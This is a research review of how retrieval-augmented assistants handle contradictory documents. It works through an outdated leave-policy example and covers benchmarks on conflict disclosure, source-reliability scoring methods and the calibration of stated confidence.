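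Both measures are crude. The word "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the acknowledgements, depending on the model. In the third question, the user says that the sources seem contradictory, so a model could repeat this without having detected the contradiction. The automated rater labelled about three times as many answers dangerous as human raters did, often because it misclassified discussions of risks as endorsements of them.

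Yu and colleagues also argue that larger models have a wider gap between acknowledging a conflict and acting on it. In the automated ratings, dangerous advice rose from 55% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 94% for the largest they tested. Human raters put the figures at only 18% and 24%. Their 24% would be 6 dangerous answers in a sample of 25, but they counted 10 in the largest model's 11 conversations that acknowledged the conflict. The claim about size is therefore weak. The results better support the finding that mentioning a conflict is poor evidence of careful advice, since an assistant can write "the documents disagree on this" and then recommend the handbook's 10 days.

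The researchers then added instructions to the third and fourth questions. The table gives the share of final answers that the automated rater labeled dangerous.

| Added instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 18% | 39% | 94% |
| Evaluate the evidence critically | 57% | 19% | 52% | – |
| Express uncertainty if evidence conflicts | 35% | 17% | 47% | 87% |
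| Prefer recently retrieved documents | 64% | 16% | 55% | 89% |
| Identify contradictions before answering | 50% | 56% | 47% | – |

Every instruction made the models acknowledge contradictions more often, but the effect on their advice varied. Telling models to express uncertainty raised acknowledgement from 51% to 87% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 24% to 92% in Llama-3-8B. Dangerous advice fell by about half in the Qwen model but rose in the Llama model. Human raters found changes in the same directions, from 15% to 8% for Qwen and from 11% to 13% for Llama, but with 25 answers in each group, these are differences of two answers at most. Mistral's rate of dangerous advice jumped to 56%, but this increase did not appear in the human ratings.

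The instruction to prefer recent documents doesn't test the effect of showing a document's age, because its labels gave the conversation turn in which the system retrieved each document, not the date it was written. A 2022 handbook retrieved for the latest question would carry the newest label. The small effects in the table therefore don't show whether models would do better if they could see that the handbook dates from 2022 and that HR approved its page in 2025.

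### Telling the user about the conflict

Disclosing a contradiction matters even when the model picks the right document, because the employee may know something the assistant doesn't, such as whether the exception in the chat message applies to their team. Miao and colleagues measured disclosure in 309 cases in which the model received contradictory passages. An answer passed only if it explicitly pointed out the contradiction and described it. GPT-4.1 passed in 18.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26.9% and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, in 44.3%.

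Miao and colleagues call this measure "conflict recognition", but a model could recognise a conflict and choose the better passage without mentioning the conflict. The grading looks sound, since the grading model agreed with human experts on 91% of a sample of these cases. A language model wrote the contradictions in all but 27 of the 309 cases, and disclosure rates were similar for natural and artificial contradictions.

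Some prompts included rules for handling evidence, such as what to do when sources conflict or information is missing. All 13 models disclosed conflicts significantly more often when these rules were present. Miao and colleagues did not assign the rules at random, so the cases with and without them may differ in other ways. Even so, an explicit instruction to report disagreements is worth trying, because the gain was consistent across all 13 models and the instruction takes very little effort to add.

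Tests of newer models compare a model's written reasoning with its explanation to the user. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and two open-weight models on documents that contradict what the models learned in training. GPT-5.4 flagged the conflict most often. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in their explanations, while Claude did the reverse. The most common failure was to follow the document without registering any conflict. The psychology questions misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings, apparently because the false material was plausible, as an outdated leave limit would be.

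Warnings were even rarer in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), which examines agents that received corrupted results from search and programming tools. When agents adopted the corrupted content, 4.2% of their final answers included a warning, or 1.5% excluding one model, Muse. Some models gave no warning even when they had detected a conflict. In search runs where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the corrupted content, 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers included a warning. These rates exclude runs in which an agent rejected the corrupted content, so they don't measure how often agents disclose conflicts overall.

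A model might report more conflicts if a developer asks about them separately. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received two incompatible instructions about which persona to adopt. They acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both instructions could be satisfied, and in 22% while carrying out an ordinary task. In another 36% of the ordinary-task responses, they mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible. Documents may differ from instructions, but an assistant could check retrieved passages for conflicts in a separate step before it writes its answer.

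Detecting a conflict between documents doesn't guarantee that the answer will mention it, even when the prompt requires it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) includes an example in which two documents date the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989. A small model was told to describe any disagreement before answering, but it replied only that the game came out in 1989. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, it reported both dates and said that the documents alone could not show which was right. The technique worked only partially and isn't ready for products, so a company would do better to have software check that a reported conflict appears in the final answer.

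Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, offer a more detailed measure that could support such a check. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. If *D*⁺ is the set of supporting documents and *D*⁻ the set of contradicting ones, the degree of conflict for a claim is

|*D*⁻| / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|)

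Suppose the search returns only the HR page and the handbook. The claim "You can carry over 5 days" is supported by one document and contradicted by the other, so it scores 1/2. The claim "HR's page gives 5 days, though an older handbook gives 10" scores 0, because the method counts a document as support if it backs any part of a claim. Lower scores are better, so the measure favors answers that disclose the conflict between documents.

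GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B answered 100 contentious questions using real web pages as sources, and between 51% and 54% of each model's claims had documents both for and against them. Prompts asking for a balanced answer lowered these shares by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and a stronger version of the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's share to 56%. A general request for balance seems to achieve less than the specific rules in the China Mobile test, though the two tests used different models and kinds of conflict.

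### Conflicts with no known right answer

The measure suits questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. It is less suitable for the leave limit, because it penalises the answer "5 days" for contradicting a handbook that HR has replaced. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, 2026) distinguishes outdated information, false sources, contested topics and questions with several valid answers, each of which calls for a different response. It cites earlier work which found that telling a model the type of conflict improved its responses by about 24 percentage points. But models often misjudge the type. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified it correctly 70% of the time, and 11 cheaper classifiers did so between 50% and 67% of the time.

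The leave records could involve more than one of these types. The handbook is outdated, the chat message may be false, and the HR page might give separate, valid limits for full-time and part-time staff. Most of the tests use a single planted contradiction, and the researchers know which side is right because they wrote it. But in a company, there may be nobody who knows whether the chat message reflects a real exception. A benchmark with "5 days" as its only correct answer would give the same mark to an assistant that ignored the message and one that suggested asking HR about it.

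Even established datasets contain outdated answers. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases in which their method disagreed with the reference labels and traced 28 to faulty labels. Some of those labels had been correct when written but were wrong by the time of the test.

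## Methods that score the reliability of each source

An assistant can warn an employee that the handbook is a weak source only if a person or a program has already judged it weak. In most of the benchmark tests, the model that wrote the answer also had to make that judgement. Other researchers have built methods that score sources in a separate step, using agreement among sources, user feedback, a model's reading of each document, or facts such as a document's type and age. Most of these scores only help the system choose between documents, and few are shown to the employee in any form.

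### Voting among sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, proposed a system called RA-RAG that decides which sources to trust by comparing their answers. Instead of putting all the passages into one prompt, RA-RAG searches each source separately and has a language model answer the question from that source alone. If a checking model finds that the passages don't support an answer, the system replaces it with "I don't know". It then groups answers that mean the same thing and holds a weighted vote. If source *i* has weight *v*ᵢ, the score of an answer *u* is

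score(*u*) = Σ *v*ᵢ, summed over every source *i* that answered *u*

and the answer with the highest score wins.

The weights come from test questions that the system generates from the documents in advance. Nobody has to supply the right answers.

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. The sources vote on each test question, and the system treats the winning answer as correct.
3. A source's estimated reliability, *w*ᵢ, is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
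4. Its new weight is *v*ᵢ = *N*·*w*ᵢ − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the weights settle.

Suppose the estimates for the leave records are 0.9 for the HR page, 0.6 for the handbook and 0.4 for chat. With three sources, the weights are 1.7, 0.8 and 0.2, so "5 days" clearly wins.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, using nine artificial sources. When seven of the sources were right only 10% of the time and the other two 90% of the time, RA-RAG with Llama 3 8B answered 55.8% of questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for an unweighted vote and 29.4% for ordinary RAG. RA-RAG did as well as a version that was given each source's true reliability. With only one bad source, the weights made no real difference (73.7%, against 74.0% for the unweighted vote).

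Voting identified the seven bad sources out of nine because they were wrong in different ways. Each gave one of nine false answers at random, so two of them would agree on a falsehood only about one time in nine, while the two good sources usually agreed on the truth. Errors in company records vary less, because everyone who saved the 2022 handbook has the same wrong number.

If a second team has saved a copy of the handbook and the system counts it as a separate source, the result of the vote changes even though the reliability estimates stay the same.

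| Answer | Score with one handbook (*N* = 3) | Score with two copies (*N* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days (HR page) | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 days (handbook) | 0.8 | 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8 |
| Everything (chat) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The margin is narrow and depends on the scaling. Hwang and colleagues allow a smaller *N* when there are many sources. If *N* stayed at 3, two copies would lose 1.6 to 1.7, and it would take three to win.

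But copies also distort the estimates. Suppose the HR page and the handbook differ on four of ten test questions, and chat doesn't cover those four. In the first round, the two copies outvote the HR page on all four. The system then rates each copy at 100% and the HR page at 60%, and "10 days" wins the carry-over vote 6 to 1.4. Further rounds don't correct the mistake, because the copies now have more weight.

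To save money, RA-RAG checks sources in order, starting with the most reliable, and stops once four have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the cost per question from 9.6 cents to less than a tenth of a cent and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But if four teams had saved copies of the handbook and all four copies outranked the HR page, the system would stop before reaching it.

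The method therefore needs several independent sources on the same facts, and a company often has just one page on a rule. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics offer little to cross-check. They also rated a breaking-news account on X by checking its posts against Google News, and estimated its reliability at 0.66 when the true figure was 0.74. They found its posts harder to check than politicians' claims because fewer sources had covered such recent news. A newly approved policy would be hard to check for the same reason. The employee also sees only the winning answer, without the votes or weights behind it.

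### Copies that look like confirmation

Language models can make a similar mistake without any formal vote. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models to judge claims about invented people, based on reports from invented news outlets. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
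|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models ignored the note and treated copies as extra evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note completely, and it did almost as well with a plain table of each report's original source. Newer models may do better, but someone would need to supply that information, and company files seldom record that one document is a copy of another.

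The apparent source of the copies also matters. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Four handbooks in four team folders would look more like copies from four outlets than from one.

The simplest remedy is to remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this with 15,084 real news articles and inserted claims, showing the model one report from each group of copies. This cut the share of copied lies that phi4 accepted from at least 57% to 9%, and lowered its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. The same step worked for Llama but lowered its acceptance of true claims by 10 points.

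Finding the copies is harder. Software that compares short runs of words linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of those reworded by a language model. In a company, it would probably catch the four saved handbooks but miss a chat message in which a manager repeats "10 days". It could also mistake a new edition of the handbook for a copy if only one number had changed, so a developer should compare the numbers before discarding anything.

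*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) handles reworded copies by prompting a model to identify where each source's support ultimately comes from. Sources with the same "evidence root" count as one. The manager's message would share a root with the handbook, but a model could work this out only if the message mentioned the handbook.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured government bodies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. A company can use this method only if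 it can retrain its model.

### Trust that spreads from user feedback

Agreement shows which documents belong together, but it doesn't show which group is right. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore add ratings from users. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that support each other, contradict each other or share a source. It then gives each document *i* a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1, choosing the scores that minimise

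Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(τᵢ − τⱼ)² + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² + λ Σ (τᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The first sum draws the scores of supporting pairs closer. The second separates the scores of contradicting pairs, so high trust in one means low trust in the other. The third covers documents with feedback, where *y*ᵢ is close to 1 if users marked the document reliable and close to 0 if they marked it unreliable. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the system's confidence in a link, and λ sets how strongly feedback affects the scores.

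For example, the sources might be two copies of the handbook and the HR page, with every weight set to 1. Without feedback, trusting only the HR page fits the formula perfectly, but so does trusting only the two handbook copies. The starting scores then determine which solution is chosen. They are higher for the handbook copies, because each copy agrees with one source and conflicts with one, while the HR page conflicts with two. If a user marks one copy as unreliable (*y* = 0), the best solution becomes 1 for the HR page and 0 for both copies, including the one nobody rated.

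A wrong rating spreads just as easily. An employee who is pleased to hear "10 days" may click thumbs-up, and the HR page's score would then fall. The formula also works poorly when three sources give different answers. With one handbook, the HR page and the chat message, a complaint about the handbook lowers its score to about 0.29 and gives the other two the same score, about 0.57. The complaint shows that the handbook is wrong, but not whether the HR page or the chat message is right.

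To rank documents, the system combines trust with *s*ᵢ, the document's similarity to the question:

*r*ᵢ = ατᵢ + (1 − α)*s*ᵢ

Li and Chen set α to 0.6. They tested the system on three sets of general-knowledge questions and planted contradictory documents for half the questions. The system's answers contained the correct answer 3 to 11 percentage points more often than those of the best competing method. Between 77% and 96% of the top five documents were factual, up from between 38% and 57%.

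The competing methods received no feedback, so part of this gain could come from the extra information. To check this, Li and Chen ran a smaller comparison, in which the full system answered 49% of questions correctly, against 36% when the ratings were used without spreading them and 31% for ordinary RAG. But in the two datasets used, each simulated source contained either only factual documents or only contradictory ones. Shared-source links were therefore more informative than they would be in a company, where HR wrote both the outdated handbook and the current page. Without those links, the system still got 44% right.

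The main tests used simulated ratings for 30% of the documents. In one test, rating 10% produced most of the gain, and ratings still helped when 40% of them were wrong. Those errors were random, but employees who believe a popular outdated document would all make the same mistake. A company would also need to trace each rating to the document behind the answer. The trust scores go to the ranking step and into the model's prompt, but the employee doesn't see them.

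### Measuring disagreement before answering

An assistant can sometimes give a useful warning without knowing which source is best. EvidentialRAG (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) measures how strongly the retrieved passages disagree and, based on that, answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer. It uses evidential deep learning, which separates support for an answer from lack of evidence.

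A small language model reads each passage and gives every candidate answer *j* an evidence score *e*ⱼ of zero or more. With *M* candidate answers, the system calculates

*S* = Σ *e*ⱼ + *M*, belief *b*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ / *S*, uncertainty *u* = *M* / *S*

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. (The evidence scores define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible probabilities of the answers.) Suppose the HR page gets an evidence score of 8 for "5 days" and the handbook gets 8 for "10 days", and these are the only candidate answers. For each document, the belief in its answer is then 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2.

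The system combines documents one after another. The conflict *K* between two of them is the sum of the products of their beliefs in incompatible answers, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The system turns a share λ of this conflict into uncertainty:

combined uncertainty = *u*₁*u*₂ + λ*K*

With Hossain and colleagues' setting of λ = 0.6, the result is 0.04 + 0.384, or about 0.42. The system answers directly if the result is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if it is at least 0.35 but below 0.65, and declines to answer if it is 0.65 or higher. At 0.42, it would tell the employee that the records disagree.

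A second copy of the handbook can remove that warning, depending on the order in which the system adds the three documents. If it adds the second copy last, uncertainty falls to about 0.22 and the assistant answers "10 days" directly. If it adds the HR page last, uncertainty is about 0.47 and the warning stays.

On questions with ambiguous or unreliable search results, EvidentialRAG made unsupported or contradicted statements in 34.8% of answers, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that tries to repair poor search results. The share of conflicting cases in which the answer described the disagreement and avoided overconfidence rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. Hossain and colleagues call this "conflict resolution", but it measures whether the answer disclosed the conflict. The average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy narrowed from 15.4 to 12.2 percentage points.

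Part of the improvement came from answering less often. The system declined 39.2% of these questions, compared with 25.1% for Corrective RAG. But this doesn't explain all of the improvement, because with higher thresholds the system declined fewer questions and also made fewer false statements. A company should therefore test the thresholds on its own records.

Only this method is designed to let its score change what the user reads, although the user sees a description of the conflict rather than the number. Its main gap is that it treats all retrieved passages as equally reliable, so it could assign a clearly worded rumour as much evidence as the HR page. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding source credibility and provenance, but a company would have to supply both.

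### Weighing documents while writing

Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, intervene as the model chooses each token of its answer. First, the model reads each document separately and answers yes or no to whether it contains enough information for the question. The document's confidence is

*q*ᵢ = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

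At each step of the answer, the system also calculates *c*ᵢ, which is high when document *i* points clearly to one next token and low when many tokens seem plausible. It adds the two scores and finds the documents with the highest and lowest totals. If **z** stands for the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens, the adjusted scores are

**z** = **z**(all documents) + ε[**z**(best document) − **z**(worst document)]

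where ε is the difference between the two totals. The best document thus pulls the wording towards its own answer, and the worst pushes it away.

Li and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow and the University of British Columbia also built DRQA, a test that resembles company records. It has 568 questions about invented company facts, such as how far a grocery chain cut its food waste in a given quarter. Each question comes with one correct document, one false one, one outdated one and two that don't answer it. The documents are emails, chats, reports and similar files. As with the handbook, only the date shows that the outdated document is old.

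| Model | Correct answers, ordinary method | Correct answers, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% | 20.3% |

The new method helped all three models, but they still got about four in five questions wrong. With ten documents per question, including two false and two outdated ones, its accuracy fell to between 12% and 13%. These are small models, and the grading may have been strict, because the reference answers include details that the questions don't ask for. The results are weak evidence of how a leading model would do.

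Most of the gain came from the yes-or-no question. For the smallest model with five documents, using *q*ᵢ alone worked about as well as using both scores, while using *c*ᵢ alone did worse than the ordinary method. But the yes-or-no question tests whether a document contains an answer, not whether the answer is true or current, so the method is better suited to discounting irrelevant documents than outdated ones. The 2022 handbook would pass easily, and would perhaps score higher than an HR page that says only "Carry-over: 5".

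Employees see neither score, because both are used only to choose the words of the answer. A company also needs access to the model's raw token scores, which providers of hosted models often restrict. Long answers take a lot of computation, because the model must process every retrieved document separately at every step.

### Authority, age and authorship

A company could instead score documents by what it already knows about them. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes a system called SmartVector that starts from the type of source. An official database gets 0.95, a policy document 0.90, a wiki page 0.75, an email 0.50 and a chat message 0.30. This starting value *C*₀ halves every 30 days, then changes with use:

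*C* = *C*₀ · 2^(−age/30) + 0.03 × (positive ratings) − 0.08 × (negative ratings) + 0.01 × ln(1 + times retrieved)

The system keeps *C* between 0.01 and 1 and ranks documents by

score = 0.35 × similarity + 0.25 × freshness + 0.25 × *C* + 0.15 × links

Freshness also halves every 30 days, and the last term rewards documents with many links to others.

Applied to the leave records, these settings favour the rumour. A week-old chat message gets about 0.28 from freshness and confidence combined. An HR page with no ratings or retrievals would match that for only about 23 days after approval, assuming equal similarity and links. After a year, even the highest possible confidence would add only 0.25, so praise from users alone could not close the gap. A leave rule doesn't become less true each month, so a company would do better to record when it takes effect and when another rule replaces it.

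Xu tested the system on invented company policies with several versions each. For some policies, he added a chat message less than two weeks old that gave a wrong value. Overall, SmartVector ranked the right document first for 61.7% of questions, compared with 31.2% for similarity alone. On questions with a chat rumour, both scored 61.9%. (Xu reports 18 such questions, though the percentages fit 21.)

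Xu's confidence term, which mixes authority with age, didn't help. Overall accuracy rose to 66.7% when he removed it, and his search for the best weights gave it a weight of zero. Similarity combined with freshness alone also reached 66.7%. Xu suggests that the term favoured older documents from authoritative sources on questions that called for the newest version. A test that scored authority and age separately would be fairer, since this result doesn't show that authority itself is useless.

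SmartVector gives the language model each document's source, version, date and scores, and instructs it to cite the source, version and date. An employee could then see "HR policy, January 2025" in the answer. But Xu tested only which document ranked first, without having a model write answers, so the test doesn't show whether those details would appear in an answer. The system also needs reliable version links and validity dates. A chat message from the head of HR would get the same score of 0.30 as one from an intern.

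A source label in the prompt can affect a model's answer even without a reliability score. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, all 13 models preferred information with a named source to information marked "No source available". Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for testing which one it follows, because in 38 of 195 comparisons, models favoured one kind of source when asked directly and the other when they had to settle a conflict.

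Labels can also influence which documents a model cites. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a thesis at Leiden University, gave GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B ten documents per question and labelled each as written by a human or by a language model. Adding these labels changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%. To measure bias, Abolghasemi swapped the labels and compared

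bias = ± average of (citation quality with true labels − citation quality with swapped labels)

with the sign set so that a positive number means a preference for documents labelled as human. All three models showed this preference, even when the label was false. In one test, the documents containing the answers were machine-written, and 45.4% of Llama 3's citations were correct with true labels. When the labels falsely said that humans had written those documents, the figure rose to 57.2%.

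The share of correct answers hardly changed, at 73.0% with true labels and 74.8% with false ones. A label can therefore change the citation an employee sees without improving the answer. The models tested are old, and "human" is not the same label as "approved by HR", so the size of the effect may be different in a company assistant. But if models respond to an "approved" label in the same way, a handbook that still has its 2022 approval mark could be cited more often because of that mark, even if the handbook is out of date.

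## Tests of whether stated confidence tracks the retrieved evidence

An assistant could tell an employee how far to trust an answer by adding a confidence level, as in "You can carry over 10 days (90% confident)". The confidence should be calibrated, and it should fall when the records behind the answer are poor. To test this, researchers ask a model for an answer and a confidence level, then compare the stated confidence with how often the answers are right.

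### Two measures of calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts *N* answers into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, accuracyₘ is the share of them that are right, and confidenceₘ is their average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated assistant scores 0.

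Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and states 90% confidence every time. For 50 of them the search returned clean passages, and 88% of the answers are right. For the other 50 it returned contradictory passages, and 50% are right. Because the stated confidence never changes, all 100 answers fall into one bin. In that bin 69 answers are right, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 21 percentage points. This is the average of a 2-point gap on the questions with clean passages and a 40-point gap on those with contradictory passages.

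The average also depends on the mix of questions. If only 10 of the 100 questions had contradictory passages, the overall gap would be about 6 points, but "90%" would be just as misleading to those ten employees. A company should therefore measure calibration separately for questions where its records conflict.

The assistant in the example could also get a perfect ECE by saying "69%" every time, but that would not help anyone decide which answers to check. A second measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The assistant scores 0.5 whether it always says "90%" or always says "69%". If it said "88%" after a clean search and "50%" after a contradictory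 one, its AUROC would rise to about 0.72 and its ECE would be 0.

A developer can often improve a poor ECE by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this because the agents in its tests overstated their chances of success but still gave numbers that were useful for ranking. Rescaling can't improve a poor AUROC, because answers with the same stated confidence will still have the same confidence after rescaling.

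### What contradictory passages do to confidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured both scores for four open models that are small by current standards (7 or 8 billion parameters). Each model answered general-knowledge questions using three passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Averaged across four sets of questions, ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the model and search method. The stated confidence was therefore far too high and only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

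To find out why, the researchers gave two of the models the correct passage alone, then the same passage with two others added. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the added passages to be irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory. The table compares each mixture with the correct passage alone.

| Passages added | ECE | Average confidence | Fall in AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Fall in AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
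|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Moderately higher | Higher | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Related but unhelpful | Higher | Higher | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Contradictory | Much higher | About the same | 9.1% | 16.1% |

Contradictory passages hurt calibration the most, raising ECE by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for the DeepSeek model. As in the worked example, accuracy fell while confidence barely changed. The models tended to choose one answer and state it about as confidently as if no passage had contradicted it.

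The rise in confidence when useless passages are added is stranger. If company models behave the same way, retrieving the canteen menu and the parking rules along with the HR page could make an assistant more confident about the carry-over limit. A developer who retrieves more passages as a precaution may then get more confident answers that are no better.

### Training a model to judge its passages

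Liu and colleagues drew up three rules for how a model should respond. It should ignore irrelevant passages, and it should fall back on what it learned in training both when no passage helps and when passages contradict each other. They then trained each model on examples of its own that followed the rules:

1. They gave the model questions with three kinds of passage sets: contradictory, consistent but padded with unhelpful passages, and wholly unhelpful.
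2. The model judged each passage, judged the set as a whole, answered the question and stated a confidence. It did this several times per question.
3. They discarded responses that misjudged the passages or ignored the rules. From the rest, they kept the response whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one.
4. They balanced the three kinds of passage sets and trained the model on the roughly 2,000 examples that remained.

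Average ECE fell for all four models, by about 11 percentage points overall. Llama's fell from 0.41 to 0.27, and its AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.75. The judgements about passages seem to matter, because training on the same answers and confidences without the judgements helped less and made both DeepSeek models worse. ECE also fell by 39% on average with passages from a real search engine.

A company that can't retrain its model could put the rules in the prompt. This lowered ECE for all four models, and Llama's improved about two-thirds as much as it did with training. But AUROC fell for the other three, so their stated confidence was lower but less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

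The rule for contradictions suits general knowledge better than company records. A model's training data may include the result of a football match, but it won't include the company's leave policy, so answering from the model's own knowledge would mean guessing from what other employers do. The useful part of the rule is that it lowers the model's confidence. Even after training, average expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.26 and 0.34, which is too high for an employee to take a stated "90%" literally.

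### Measurements on newer models

Recent leading models are better calibrated in general than older ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested many models, found an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, compared with 0.20 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a text is faithful to its source. It found that the verdicts of GPT, Claude and Gemini models released after 2025 agree better with their stated confidence than earlier models' verdicts did.

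The test whose documents most resemble a company's files is in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Six models acted as analysts at an invented finance and insurance firm, searching a folder of credit memos, committee minutes, mandates and notices. They answered 41 questions three times each, both with only the documents they needed and with the whole folder. Every model was less accurate with the whole folder, by 4 to 18 percentage points.

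Sánchez compares confidence with accuracy in most detail for two of the models. The table covers answers that those models gave with at least 90% confidence.

| Model | Documents supplied | Answers at 90% or above | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Only those needed | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Whole folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Only those needed | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
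| Claude Fable 5 | Whole folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, so its confidence was of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5's confidence was more informative. When it had the whole folder to search, it gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and only one of them was right. But its most confident answers became less accurate when there was more to search, while the stated confidence fell by only one point.

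These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". The six models together gave 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence, but that figure fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. The extra documents were mostly clutter, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of contradictions as the NOVA experiment did. Contradictions could widen the gap further.

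*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports a larger effect from tests run in August 2026, in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions with and without web search. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.10 to 0.17, which Kale attributes to overconfidence. However, a model that is right 90.7% of the time can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, because its confidence can't exceed 100%. Either part of the 0.17 error has another cause, such as too little confidence in some right answers, or the accuracy and ECE figures cover different questions. The Sonnet figures have the same problem, so this is weak evidence that search makes leading models overconfident.

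*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, using only questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without any tools, 90% when a prompt told it to search, and 95% after training to use search. On mathematics problems, being able to run code lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to between 87% and 92%. The researchers suggest that this is because code gives definite feedback, whereas a search returns text of uncertain quality. A search for the carry-over limit will always return something about leave, but nothing in the result will show that the rule has changed.

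Xuan and colleagues also trained small models with a reward that depends on confidence. A right answer earns 1 point or more, rising with the model's confidence, while a wrong answer earns 0 or less, falling as confidence rises. This cut ECE by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. As with NOVA, the training used questions with known answers, which a company would have to supply for its own records.

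### Sure of the document or sure of the rule

When an assistant says it is 95% confident in "10 days", that figure might cover only whether the handbook says so, not whether the handbook is still in force. If the assistant had a 98% chance of having read the handbook correctly, but the handbook had only a 30% chance of still being in force, the answer would have about a 29% chance of being right (0.98 × 0.30), assuming any newer rule gives a different number.

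Research on whether retrieved passages are good enough to answer from has mostly examined how models read them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the now common practice of asking whether the passages are sufficient. It defines passages as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. A model can apply this definition without knowing the true answer, so it can check sufficiency while the assistant is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

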